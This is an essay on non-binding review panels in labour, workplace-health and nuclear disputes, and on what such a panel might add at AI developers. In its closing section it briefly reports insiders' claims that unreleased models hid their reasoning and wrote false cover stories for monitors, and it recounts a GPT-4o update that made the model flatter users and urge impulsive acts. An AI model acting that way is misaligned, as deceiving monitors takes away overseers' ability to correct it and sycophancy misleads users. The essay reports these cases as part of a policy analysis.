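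This is probably the best evidence that a rejected report can still matter. But it relies on the negotiators' own judgment of how close the result was, and there were other pressures. Strikes, or strike threats that management acknowledged, occurred in about a quarter of the rejection cases. Among the negotiators in the later group who gave an opinion, 86% on the union side and 48% on the management side said fact-finding was not an adequate substitute for the right to strike.

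Fact-finding may also have affected the bargaining that came before it. Three-quarters of negotiators told Word that they had not held back offers in anticipation of a fact finder. But more than 60% of the New York fact finders he and a colleague asked said that the parties did hold back offers. Fact finders may be better placed to notice this, and negotiators have a reason not to admit it.

In *Fact-Finding Effectiveness*, Hebdon (2001) found no significant decline in the success of fact-finding in New York in the 1990s, when public budgets were under more pressure. He measured success by whether the parties accepted the report outright and by how close the final settlement came to the recommendations. He partly credited a 1991 policy change, when the state began asking fact finders to act more like judges and leave compromise to its professional mediators. He argued that a well-reasoned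 judgment could put more public pressure on extreme positions. He also found that full-time neutrals did better in this role than other fact finders.

Hebdon's finding is encouraging for a safety panel, which would have to judge evidence rather than look for a midpoint. But the New York settlements were still compromises over pay and conditions, and public employers, unlike AI developers, answer to voters.

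### Why New York gave its police and firefighters binding arbitration

New York's legislature came to think that non-binding reports were not enough for some workers. *The Long-Haul Effects of Interest Arbitration* (Kochan, Lipsky and colleagues, 2009) records nearly forty public-sector strikes in the two years after the Taylor Law passed, even though the law banned them. In 1969 the legislature was dissatisfied with the procedures and encouraged parties to choose binding arbitration. In 1974 it made arbitration compulsory for police and firefighters, initially as a three-year experiment.

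The most likely reason is that a strike by these workers would be especially dangerous. Kochan and colleagues say the main purpose of arbitration is to prevent stoppages in essential services. They also found that, under fact-finding, police and firefighters had relied more on the state's impasse procedures with each round of bargaining.

No police or fire unit covered by the arbitration law staged a full strike in the following three decades. New York's teachers, who still had no compulsory arbitration, struck 33 times between 1977 and 2007. The comparison favours arbitration but doesn't prove it caused the difference. Police and firefighters had not struck in their last round of bargaining under fact-finding either, and Kochan and colleagues think the strike ban may have mattered at least as much as arbitration.

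The change did not make the parties permanently dependent on arbitrators, though critics had feared it would. Arbitrators decided 31% of police contracts in the early years but only about 9% between 1995 and 2007. For firefighters, the figure fell from 26% to 7%. Arbitrated raises were about the same as negotiated ones. Most parties may still settle when a binding decision is available. An AI developer might therefore lose less freedom to a binding procedure than it expects, at least in disputes where a compromise is possible.

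### Two boards and a strike on the Long Island Rail Road

The most detailed recent test comes from the Long Island Rail Road, a commuter railway owned by New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA). Five unions represented about 3,500 of its employees, roughly half of the unionised workforce. Their contracts came up for renewal in June 2023.

The railway's other unions had accepted raises of 3%, 3% and 3.5% over three years. The five unions agreed to those figures but wanted a fourth year at 6.5%, because prices had risen faster than their pay. The MTA argued that an extra raise would disrupt the pattern it had set across its workforce. It also wanted to change work rules, including one that gave engineers an extra day's pay for driving both an electric and a diesel train on the same day.

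In August 2025 the federal mediation agency urged both sides to accept binding arbitration. The railway agreed, but all five unions refused. In September they asked the president to appoint an emergency board, which postponed any strike.

In October, *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 253* (2025) recommended a fourth-year raise of 4.5%, which the board had calculated would roughly preserve employees' buying power over the whole contract. The board found that the MTA could afford a modest increase, noting that the 2% in the MTA's budget was only a placeholder and that earlier raises had exceeded such estimates.

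The board rejected every proposed change to the work rules except electronic pay, which the unions did not oppose. It found that the railway had not supported its case with evidence and that the two sides had never properly bargained over the changes. Yet it acknowledged that the railway had tried to discuss the rules and the unions had refused. A party can therefore gain from refusing to talk if the panel treats the lack of discussion as a reason to leave things as they are. At an AI developer, management could benefit in the same way by refusing to discuss a disputed test.

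The MTA announced the same day that it rejected the recommendations (Lassen, 2025, *MTA rejects Presidential Emergency Board recommendations in Long Island Rail Road dispute*). The unions welcomed the recommendations but did not fully accept them. At a public hearing in November, they said that 4.5% would at best keep up with inflation and that they wanted a real increase.

*Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 254* (2026) describes what happened in between. The unions told the railway that any new offer must be worth at least as much as the October recommendations. The railway refused to accept preconditions, and the two sides did not meet. The recommendations had given the unions a minimum to insist on rather than giving both sides a point to settle around.

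In their final offer to this second board, the unions came down from 6.5% to 5%. The railway offered 3% for the fourth year, along with a list of work-rule changes. According to the October board, the railway had already proposed 3% for a fourth year during mediation, at least in some versions of its offer. The October report therefore probably influenced the MTA less than coverage in Newsday, a Long Island newspaper, suggested when it presented the fourth-year offer as a change in position after that report.

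In March 2026 the board chose the unions' offer as the more reasonable, but it did not clearly endorse 5%. *Second Presidential Emergency Board finds for unions in dispute with LIRR* (Lassen, 2026) quotes the board's explanation that the railway's insistence on all its rule changes made its offer less reasonable, regardless of the size of the raises. The MTA rejected this report too, and at the end of April its *LIRR Labor Update* (2026) still listed 3% as its offer and 5% as the unions' demand.

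The unions struck on 16 May, closing the busiest commuter railway in the country. Governor Kathy Hochul announced a deal on the night of 18 May, and trains began running again the next day.

### Did the settlement match the first report?

The Transportation Communications Union's *Deal Reached on LIRR* (2026) called the settlement "largely consistent" with the October recommendations. The union was describing its own success, so the claim needs checking. The first three raises matched, but both sides had agreed on them before the board was appointed, so the useful comparison is of the terms still in dispute.

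| Disputed term | Recommendation, October 2025 | Settlement, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise in the fourth year | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Length of the contract | About 49 months | Final year extended by six weeks, with no further raise |
| Work rules | No changes except electronic pay | Electronic pay, and up to 16 hours a year of computer-based training in employees' own time |

The settlement terms come from Newsday (2026), which spoke to people on both sides, and from *MTA board approves LIRR unions’ contract, formalizing agreement that ended strike* (Vesey, 2026). The union's claim is fair about the headline raise but less fair about the other terms, because the board had recommended a shorter contract and no training in employees' own time.

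The extra six weeks also make the raise worth less. Spreading 4.5% over 58 weeks instead of 52 gives about 4% a year. John Samuelsen, president of the union that represents the city's bus and subway workers, also put it at about 4%. The MTA puts it at about 3.8%, counting other savings.

This makes it harder to tell how much influence the board had. The headline figure matches its recommendation exactly, which suggests that the recommendation served as a focal point. But the real value is close to 4%, the midpoint between the final offers of 3% and 5%, which the parties could have reached without any report. Perhaps the report gave union leaders a number they could defend to their members, while the railway recovered part of the cost elsewhere.

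The October board had also tried to anticipate what the parties would accept. It quoted an earlier board's view that recommendations "should mirror results that would be achieved" through genuine bargaining, and it thought a voluntary deal that included the disputed work rules was highly unlikely. A panel that tries to match the likely settlement will often recommend something close to it, which is a reason to be cautious about all the field studies that measure success by how close the recommendations were to the settlement.

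### How much did the right to strike matter?

The unions had asked for both boards, and both largely sided with the unions, but the MTA kept rejecting their findings until the strike began. On the last day of the strike, the two sides were still about one percentage point apart on the 2026 raise, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The unions were still citing the two reports to support their position.

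People involved disagree about what the strike achieved. A union source told Newsday that essentially the same deal had been available on 15 May, the day before the strike, but that MTA officials could not get the governor's approval. A state source denied this and said the parties had agreed on the cost-saving terms only on 18 May. The union source's account implies that the strike mainly changed the governor's mind, while the state source's account implies that it also changed the deal.

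An MTA official, who hoped the state would extend its strike ban to the railway's workers, told Newsday that for the unions, "leveraging absolute public calamity is a really huge bargaining chip." The unions refused binding arbitration, which also suggests that they valued the strike threat highly, although they may simply have expected an arbitrator to side with the MTA.

The threat of a strike can be enough to bring about a settlement. In December 2013 an earlier board recommended raises totalling 18.4% over six years for the railway's employees, their union SMART reported at the time. The parties reached a deal in 2014, just in time to avoid a strike.

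The reports probably had some effect. Other unions at the railway could also have struck under federal law, but they accepted the three-year deal. The boards gave the five holdouts a neutral judgment that their demand for a fourth year was reasonable, which may have helped them stay united and keep public sympathy. Most plausibly, the reports strengthened the unions' case for a particular figure, while the strike made it expensive for the MTA to keep refusing.

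The laboratory results are consistent with this. In Dickinson and Hunnicutt's second study, the cost of disagreement made a much larger difference than the suggestion did. Students who would lose everything by disagreeing failed to settle in only 11% of rounds, with or without a suggestion. Those who could fall back on an arbitrator at no cost failed to settle in 36% to 50% of rounds, depending on the rules.

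Disagreement over a deployed system may put little pressure on an AI developer's management, because the system stays in use and continues to earn money while the argument goes on. A panel's report would then have to create the pressure by itself, whereas on the Long Island Rail Road it added to existing pressure.

### From dividing money to finding out what is true

All of this evidence concerns terms that the parties were free to choose, such as a 4.5% raise. A raise isn't true or false, so the dispute is over if both sides accept it. But staff and management could both accept a panel's finding on whether a system can help someone build a weapon and still be wrong.

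The experiments show why a high settlement rate would be a poor measure of success for a safety panel. The suggestions in Dickinson and Hunnicutt's studies were drawn at random. They carried some information about how the arbitrator might decide, but none about which student deserved more. Even so, some deals seemed to move towards the suggestions, even when these were unusually high or low. This may be harmless in a pay dispute, where an arbitrary settlement can be better than a long strike, but in a safety dispute it could lead both sides towards a mistake.

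The two sides in the Long Island case did disagree about a fact, which was how much the MTA could afford. Newsday reported that the 2013 board had found that the MTA's finances did not prevent raises that were "otherwise warranted". Twelve years later, the MTA again cited its budget in refusing raises, and the October board again found that it could pay for a modest increase. The MTA's circumstances had changed, so it was entitled to raise the issue again, but the earlier finding hadn't settled how the parties should judge such claims.

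The MTA also did not concede the point after the second finding. News 12 reported that during negotiations the MTA's chief financial officer warned that fares might have to rise by 8% instead of the planned 4% if the unions got everything they wanted. After the deal, the MTA and the governor said there would be no additional increase. Each side could reconcile this with what it had said before. The unions took it as proof that the warning had been false, while the MTA credited the savings it had won in the final terms.

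A panel could still change the outcome of a factual dispute if its report gave new information to someone willing to act on it. An executive who hadn't known that testers used an outdated version of a model might order new tests, even without a strike or public pressure. Bargaining experiments cannot measure this effect, because their outcomes don't depend on anyone discovering a fact about the world.

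March 2027, when the planned fare increase is due, will provide a rough test of the MTA's forecast. A finding that an AI system lacks a dangerous ability may have no set date for such a test, and the first clear sign that it was wrong could be an accident or an attack.

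## How has non-binding review worked when the dispute was about safety?

Some workers can already take a safety dispute to people who had no part in it. Nurses in Ontario can take a complaint about dangerous workloads to a committee of three other nurses. American employees can ask government scientists to test their workplace for health hazards. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, can have colleagues from other offices examine a technical dissent.

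Like pay panels, these reviewers make recommendations that management can reject. But they often deal with questions that have a right answer, such as how much lead is in a worker's blood, so their record is a better guide to what a panel could do at an AI developer.

### Nurses who think their workload endangers patients

The Ontario Nurses' Association, a union, has agreements with hospitals that let nurses challenge a workload they consider unsafe. London Health Sciences Centre's *Workload Report Form Guidelines And Tips On Its Use* describes the process at one hospital. A nurse who can't settle the problem with a manager has 20 days from the manager's response to send a written report to a joint committee of the hospital and the union. If that committee can't agree on recommendations, the complaint goes to an Independent Assessment Committee.

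All three members of this Ontario committee are registered nurses, so they already understand the work they are judging. The union chooses one member, the hospital chooses another, and the chair comes from a list of independent nurses. San Francisco's school panel had a similar structure, but its chair was a professional arbitrator.

The Independent Assessment Committee (2023) for Campbellford Memorial Hospital spent three days in June hearing a complaint from nurses on the medical and surgical ward. Its 102-page report, released in August, made 141 recommendations, Global News reported. One was to dissolve the hospital's float pool, a group of nurses who fill gaps on different wards, and use the pool's resources to improve conditions on the nurses' ward. Others dealt with staffing levels, recruitment and retention.

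The hospital did not have to do any of this. After a similar hearing in Kingston, Mallette, Gabrielli and Bournes (2024), in *Independent Assessment Committee Report*, wrote only that they hoped their recommendations would help the two sides reach "mutually agreeable resolutions". The recommendations were unanimous, even though Gabrielli was the union's nominee and Bournes the hospital's. A hospital that rejects a unanimous report has to reject its own nominee's advice, which is probably harder to justify than rejecting the union's.

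It is hard to find out whether hospitals carry out the recommendations. There appears to be no public count of how many of the 141 recommendations Campbellford implemented. The Ontario Nurses' Association reports that hospitals have implemented almost all the recommendations from a group of recent cases, but it presented those cases as examples of its success. Even an accurate count could mislead, because a hospital could implement 130 of 141 recommendations and leave out the few that matter most, such as those that require it to hire more nurses.

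Some hospitals have also faced more than one committee. The Ontario Nurses' Association's *Expert Nursing Panel Makes 18 Recommendations to Improve Care for Hemodialysis Patients* (2016) announced the third report on Humber River Hospital, where dialysis nurses had been raising concerns since 2011. Southlake Regional Health Centre had one committee for its emergency department in 2017 and another in 2021 for a unit that assesses new patients. The second made 157 recommendations on violence, staffing and workload, according to the Ontario Nurses' Association's *Expert Nursing Panel Report Released* (2021). Southlake may have followed the first report in its emergency department, but that report evidently did not prevent similar problems in the other unit.

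The union also pointed out that Southlake's nurses had repeatedly documented the problems. Records like these are useful to a committee because nurses write them when the problems occur, before anyone knows there will be a hearing.

### Government scientists who test the workplace

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) is a US government agency that researches workplace health. Employees, employers and union officials can ask NIOSH for a free Health Hazard Evaluation. Once it has a written request, the agency has legal authority to enter the workplace. Certain employers must then provide information, make employees available for medical tests and let NIOSH scientists measure exposures. This gives NIOSH much better access than a committee that relies on what the two sides bring to a hearing. But its scientists are not inspectors and cannot issue fines. They write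 a report with recommendations, which NIOSH publishes.

NIOSH evidently handles many requests without visiting the site. Its *Health Hazard Evaluation (HHE) Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records 152 requests, 14 site visits and emergency deployments, 18 final reports and 51 letters to employers, employees or unions. These counts do not correspond exactly. Some requests were invalid because they came from people such as customers or former employees, and some of the reports probably came from requests made in earlier years.

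Managers requested four of the five cases that NIOSH chose to describe in detail, and a union requested the fifth. Judging by these cases, the programme is not mainly a way for dissenting staff to challenge management.

One of the managers ran a shipbuilding and repair company and was worried about metals and noise. NIOSH measured both and found that some workers were breathing more manganese than NIOSH recommends, and that some were exposed to noise above the legal limit. If staff and management had disagreed about these hazards, the measurements would probably have resolved the dispute, because the limits existed before anyone took a sample.

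The evidence in the union's case was less clear. The union represented telecommunications workers who repaired old lead-sheathed cables. Only one air sample exceeded the level at which the law requires an employer to act. But every worker NIOSH tested had lead on their hands, even after routine washing, and some had blood lead levels above those recommended by public health agencies. An employer with only the air samples could have argued in good faith that the problem was small.

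NIOSH investigated a pulp and paper mill where workers had caught blastomycosis, a fungal infection. Its scientists sampled indoors and outdoors, checked the ventilation, questioned workers and offered them urine tests. They found that 162 of 645 workers met their definition of a case, but none of the environmental samples contained the fungus. If nobody had been ill, these samples could have made the mill look safe. Because the illnesses had already shown that something was wrong, NIOSH still recommended looking for pooled water, drying it out and maintaining the ventilation properly.

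### Do employers follow NIOSH's recommendations?

The best available figures come from NIOSH's *Survey Results*, which covers 130 workers and employers who gave feedback between 2013 and 2017. Of these, 76% reported that the workplace had made changes based on the recommendations, and 84% considered the recommendations practical.

This is encouraging, but the 76% figure isn't the share of recommendations that employers adopted, because a respondent could truthfully report a change if the employer had followed one recommendation out of ten. People who were pleased with the evaluation may also have been more likely to reply, and the published results don't separate workers from employers.

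A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also judged that the programme had a "major impact" on occupational health, and recommended expanding it as resources allowed. The National Academies' *Impacts of the Health Hazard Evaluation Program* defines impact broadly, however, to include passing information to other employers and influencing research and regulators, as well as reducing risk in the workplaces NIOSH had investigated. A report can therefore be valuable even if the employer who receives it does little. NIOSH counted more than 20,000 downloads of its reports in 2025.

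The programme's main weakness may be that it depends on the government. Layoffs at NIOSH in April 2025 disrupted the programme's investigations, although CBS News reported in May that the staff working on them were back. The government reversed its wider cuts to the agency in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Reverses Deep Cuts to Safety Agency, Reinstating Hundreds* (2026). By then, 233 employees, about 22% of the staff, had left over the previous year, the trade magazine ISHN reported.

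NIOSH has continued its evaluations. AIHA's *New NIOSH Dashboard Highlights Its Health Hazard Evaluations* (2026) describes current cases involving nitroglycerin at an explosives manufacturer and cannabis dust at a processing plant, as well as a public dashboard of requests that NIOSH launched in April 2026. But employees who needed an evaluation in April 2025 had no substitute with the same right to enter the workplace. If an AI developer paid for its own panel, it could interrupt reviews in the same way whenever it liked.

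### An inspector's dissent at Diablo Canyon

At the NRC, an employee who disagrees with the agency's position on a technical or regulatory matter can file a "differing professional opinion". Michael Peck did this in July 2013. He had been the agency's lead inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast, for five years. He thought the NRC was letting the plant's operator, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), break the terms of its licence.

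An American nuclear plant must be able to shut down safely after the strongest earthquake that could credibly affect its site, which the NRC calls the safe shutdown earthquake. Diablo Canyon's licence documents set it at a peak ground acceleration of 0.4 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. PG&E had also separately evaluated a larger earthquake on the Hosgri fault, which geologists discovered offshore while the plant was under construction.

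In 2011 PG&E reported that three other faults nearby could shake the plant harder than the safe shutdown earthquake, though less than the Hosgri.

| Earthquake | Peak ground acceleration |
|---|---|
| Safe shutdown earthquake in the licence documents | 0.40 g |
| Los Osos fault | 0.60 g |
| Shoreline fault | 0.62 g |
| San Luis Bay fault | 0.68 g |
| Hosgri evaluation | 0.75 g |

NRC staff saw no need to shut the plant, since PG&E had already shown that the plant could survive 0.75 g. Peck replied that the two older figures were not comparable, because PG&E had used more lenient assumptions in the Hosgri evaluation. For example, it assumed damping of 4% in the reactor's coolant loop instead of 1%. Damping measures how quickly a vibration loses energy, so a higher figure leads to a lower estimate of the stress on the pipes. PG&E also left out the possibility that a coolant pipe would break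 during the earthquake.

The effect could be large. *Letter from Dr. Michael Peck to Senator Barbara Boxer* (2015) gives the example of the mechanisms on top of the reactor that move the control rods. PG&E calculated that the smaller earthquake would put about twice as much stress on them as the larger one. A plant could therefore pass the Hosgri evaluation and still fail the stricter one if PG&E repeated that evaluation with the new ground motions.

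In October 2011 PG&E asked the NRC for permission to use the Hosgri method for the safe shutdown earthquake. By Peck's account, the agency's technical reviewers concluded that the method was unsuitable, and PG&E withdrew its request a year later. The NRC then told the company to add the Shoreline fault to its safety documents as a lesser case of the Hosgri. Peck thought this in practice gave PG&E the permission that the reviewers had refused.

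In his dissent, which the campaign group Friends of the Earth posted as *Differing Professional Opinion*, he called on the NRC to enforce the licence. He wanted the reactors shut until PG&E showed the equipment could cope with the higher stresses, or until the agency formally granted an exemption. The reactors kept running during the review.

### The panel and the appeal

The NRC's procedure gives a lot of power to the manager whose office is being challenged. The dissent goes to the head of the office whose position it disputes. That manager appoints a panel of three, receives its report and decides what to do. The manager must give the dissenter a decision and, within two weeks, assign any follow-up work with completion dates. The dissenter can then appeal to the agency's executive director. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request* contains documents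 describing these rules as they stood in 2013 and 2014, and the agency may have changed some details since.

Peck had some influence over the choice of panel. When he objected to one proposed member, who worked in the same division as a scientist largely responsible for the NRC's position, the agency proposed somebody else. Peck noted that the replacement came from that division too, but he said the panel should be fine as long as the scientist had no input.

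The NRC aimed to decide within 120 days and took 302. It blamed the complexity of the case, a government shutdown and the time needed to get information from PG&E, among other things. The decision was still relevant because a nuclear plant runs for decades, but an AI developer might have replaced the disputed model by then.

The panel finished in May 2014 and found against Peck. According to the local newspaper New Times, it concluded that PG&E did not need a licence amendment because the Shoreline fault's ground motions "do not exceed the levels evaluated" when the NRC licensed the plant. The panel saw no significant immediate concern about earthquakes and thought NRC staff had followed the right process.

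The panel did accept part of Peck's case. According to New Times' *Solid Ground*, it credited him with exposing ambiguities in the licence. It also found that the NRC had no formal guidance on evaluating new information about natural hazards, which had led to "differing interpretations". The panel expected a new seismic study, which the NRC had required after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, to provide a better framework.

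Peck, in *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*, objected that the panel had assumed the point in dispute. The panel treated the Hosgri evaluation as one of the plant's safe shutdown earthquakes and, in his view, never explained why. When he asked the chairman, the chairman referred him to a section of PG&E's safety documents. PG&E had added that section on the NRC's instructions in September 2013, two months after Peck filed his dissent.

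Peck appealed in June. Mark Satorius, the executive director, rejected the appeal in September, saying Peck had defined the plant's licensing basis too narrowly by excluding the Hosgri evaluation. The two men may have been partly arguing about different things. In his letter to Senator Boxer, Peck accepted that PG&E's commitments about the Hosgri belonged to the licensing basis, the full set of requirements on the plant, but denied that they belonged to the design basis, the narrower set that determines what the equipment must withstand.

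Satorius also told Peck in a memo that the two of them had agreed at a July meeting that the issue posed no immediate or significant safety concern, according to the industry blog NEI Nuclear Notes (2014), which quotes the memo. He called this agreement a "compelling basis" for his decision.

Peck had never argued otherwise. He complained that PG&E was using up safety margins without permission, and he compared this with the sea wall at Fukushima. By his account, a seismologist recognised in 2004 that the wall was too low, but a large tsunami seemed so unlikely that this did not count as an immediate problem either. A similar misunderstanding could easily arise at an AI developer. If staff complained that the company had skipped a step in its own safety framework, a finding that the system posed no immediate danger would not address their complaint.

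The appeal decision was probably reasonable on whether the reactors had to shut down immediately. It is less convincing on the licence question, since the NRC's own reviewers had found the Hosgri method unsuitable for the role the panel said the method already had. The Union of Concerned Scientists went further in *Diablo Canyon*, citing internal NRC emails and concluding that there was "little doubt" Peck was right. But the group wrote this before the NRC had released the panel's reasons.

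A dissent can lead to changes even when it fails. According to NRC records, the executive director supported the panel's conclusions in a case about nuclear fuel facilities in 2008, but also asked for a review of the agency's licensing guidance. Peck's panel likewise found a gap in guidance that would have affected other plants.

### Who decided what the public could see

An NRC case file contains the dissent, the panel's report, management's decision and any appeal papers. The dissenter decides whether the file becomes public, and can ask the agency to remove his or her name first. This gives the weaker side more control than under the pay procedures, where the law determines what happens to the report. However, the dissenter gets this choice only at the end of the process, and the office in dispute checks the file for anything it should withhold.

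The public saw Peck's argument before the panel's findings. Somebody leaked his dissent in August 2014, while the panel's report was still confidential. News organisations covered it without the NRC's reply, and a senator's staff asked for a copy and a briefing, according to internal NRC emails. The agency then hurried to prepare the file and released it the day after Satorius signed his decision. The NRC might have been better off publishing the panel's findings in May, but its rules required it to wait until an appeal was no longer possible and to get Peck's consent.

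The Ontario nurses' union posts many of the committees' reports on its website, so nurses don't depend on leaks. Those reports discuss staffing, which a hospital can't easily call a secret. An AI developer would have more secrets to protect, but the Diablo Canyon case suggests that a dispute can become public even when the report is confidential.

### What someone could measure, and what depended on a model

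These cases involved very different kinds of evidence.

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Are shipyard workers breathing too much manganese? | Sample the air and compare it with an existing limit |
| Does a hospital ward lose too many nurses? | Count those who leave, then judge how many is too many |
| Which earthquake method does Diablo Canyon's licence require? | Read the licence documents and take legal advice |
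| How likely is an earthquake to damage a reactor core? | Model faults that may not move in anyone's lifetime |

NIOSH has the easiest task because it can often take a measurement. The nurses' committees can count staff but then have to make a professional judgment. After an earlier hearing in Kingston, a committee agreed with the union that turnover in the intensive care unit was much higher than desired, according to the Ontario Nurses' Association's *Independent Panel Makes 56 Recommendations to Fix Nursing Workload Concerns* (2013). That finding depends on turnover figures that anyone can check and on a judgment about what level is desirable.

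Peck wanted to know what the licence required, given the earthquake estimates. He told the NRC that his dispute was "really not about seismic technical issues" and that he was assuming all the estimates were correct, so it does not belong in the last row of the table. The evidence was on paper, and a panel should have been able to settle the question. Peck asked the panel to get an opinion from the agency's lawyers, and as far as he knew, it never did. The panel therefore failed to persuade him more because of how it explained itself than because earthquakes are hard to predict.

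The predictions are a harder problem and are still disputed. In its post-Fukushima study, PG&E (2015) found that shaking at some frequencies could exceed the safe shutdown earthquake, so it had to carry out a full seismic risk assessment. In March 2024 three campaign groups petitioned the NRC to close the plant immediately, arguing that thrust earthquakes, in which one block of rock is pushed up over another, happen more often near the plant than PG&E had assumed (NRC, *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, 2025).

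PG&E had estimated in 2018 that an earthquake would damage a reactor core about once in 33,000 years (3×10⁻⁵ a year). According to the NRC, the petitioners' estimate was once in 715 years (1.4×10⁻³ a year), nearly 50 times as often. Experience is unlikely to show who is right, because even on the petitioners' estimate the plant would have a 97% chance of going 20 years without such damage, compared with more than 99.9% on PG&E's.

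A panel can still help with a question like this by checking a model's assumptions. California has a standing panel of state experts to do this. In February 2026, more than 17 years after the discovery of the Shoreline fault, the panel was still examining PG&E's latest study, after an initial review led to requests for clarification and more documentation from the company (Seitz, Dawson and Johnson, 2026, *Independent Peer Review Panel Response To PG&E's 2024 Updated Seismic Assessment*).

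### Whether the losing side accepted the answer

Most of the satisfied people in these cases had got what they wanted. In *Independent Nursing Panel Issues 101 Recommendations to Improve Nurse Staffing, Patient Safety* (2024), the Ontario Nurses' Association said it was "extremely pleased" with a committee that made 101 recommendations about an emergency department in Brantford. This is weak evidence of how the union would have reacted to a committee that found the department safe.

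NIOSH has a little evidence of how people react when it does not confirm their fears. A safety coordinator at a health department laboratory told the agency that its visit had shown staff that "the safety team was taking their concerns seriously", even though NIOSH found no health hazards. This account is plausible, but the coordinator belonged to the safety team, and the staff who had raised the concerns might have described the visit differently. In the 2013–2017 survey, 92% of respondents said they would request another evaluation if they were worried about a hazard, but NIOSH did not report how many of them had received an answer they disliked.

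Peck lost and did not accept the result. He had offered to withdraw his dissent if the panel could resolve the issue consistently with the agency's rules and the plant's licence. Afterwards he told New Times that "they didn't address the issues." He might have rejected any adverse finding, but his objections were specific, and the panel could have answered them by showing which part of the licence he had misread. Agreeing on a panel's members is evidently not enough to make a dissenter accept its findings.

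With no further appeal available inside the NRC, Peck wrote to Senator Boxer in January 2015 and set out the whole argument again.

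## What can AI staff do now, and what would a panel add?

Staff at AI developers have no procedure comparable to the NRC's, and some talk to the press instead. Mills reported the doubts at Anthropic and OpenAI for the news site Axios in November 2026, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal arguments.

### Doubts about unreleased models

Those people said that both companies had models far more powerful than anything they had released, and that these models had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Researchers described models that hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The insiders disagreed about the remedy. One option was to keep the most capable models for internal use, while some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would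 put profits ahead of safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Neither reply, as Axios printed it, addressed the claim that models had hidden their reasoning. A journalist can ask about this but can't make a company answer. A panel with access to the test transcripts could check how often models hid their reasoning, which models did it, and whether management knew. It would help much less with whether to stop training, because that decision depends mainly on forecasts and on how much risk people will accept.

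Anthropic's spokesperson also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An unreleased model that a company's own researchers use every day is already a deployed system. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety events, including a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A panel that staff could call only before a public release would come too late for incidents like that one.

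### An update that felt "slightly off"

A 2025 disagreement at OpenAI is easier to follow because it concerned a released system and the company published an account of it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

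OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding responses that score well on several measures. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main measure that limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Management chose to rely on the scores and launch the update, which OpenAI later said was "the wrong call." The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

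If the testers had been able to ask for a panel before the launch, they would have had trouble saying what the dispute was about. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. It would have been hard to prove at a hearing that something was wrong with the model's tone.

But a competent panel would probably have asked which of the good scores were relevant to the complaint. It could have learned in an afternoon, from a list of the tests, that OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. This finding would have removed management's best reason for ignoring the testers, though it would not have shown that the update was sycophantic.

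A panel would not have helped after the launch, because ordinary use exposed the problem within two days and even Ohio's fact finders have 14. Panels suit disputes that last for weeks, such as one over a safeguard that the company keeps using across several models.

OpenAI promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgment. Both changes should help, but management still decides how much the evidence counts, and the published account is management's own. It does not record whether any tester asked for a delay or what the testers thought of the decision.

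### A resignation over military contracts

The most public dispute of 2026 about systems for outside customers took place at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Sofia Liguori, a theoretical physicist and researcher there, resigned because she believed the company's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated decisions to kill. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) interviewed her and two current employees who support a union. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 600 Google employees had already signed an open letter against a deal with the Pentagon.

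Part of Liguori's complaint would suit a panel well. A panel with access to the contracts could read them and report what oversight they require, much as Peck wanted somebody to read Diablo Canyon's licence. The panel might have to keep the wording secret, but it could still say whether the requirement exists. A finding of fact would not settle the moral question of whether Google should sell AI to armed forces at all.

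Liguori also made public a clause in DeepMind's employment contract that bars researchers for life from sharing negative opinions about the company. She told Steinhorn that she had found nothing as restrictive at any other leading AI developer. Dozens of employees discussed the clause internally, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), which relays reporting by the Washington Post. One employee said the clause was meant "to basically intimidate people," even if the company could not enforce it.

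Under British law, a clause forbidding staff to criticise their employer is void where it would prevent a protected whistleblowing disclosure, and a warning about danger to anyone's health or safety can qualify. But a researcher has to judge in advance whether a criticism meets the legal conditions, which are stricter for speaking to the press than for telling the employer. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend the clause in existing contracts. A panel would need at least that change, since staff can't argue their case if their contracts forbid them to criticise the employer.

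### Where staff can take a warning

Restrictions like DeepMind's were a main target of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in June 2024. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. If those routes failed, they wanted freedom to go public without retaliation. The independent organisation is the closest thing in the letter to a panel, but the signatories wanted it to receive warnings and did not ask for a hearing at which management would have to reply.

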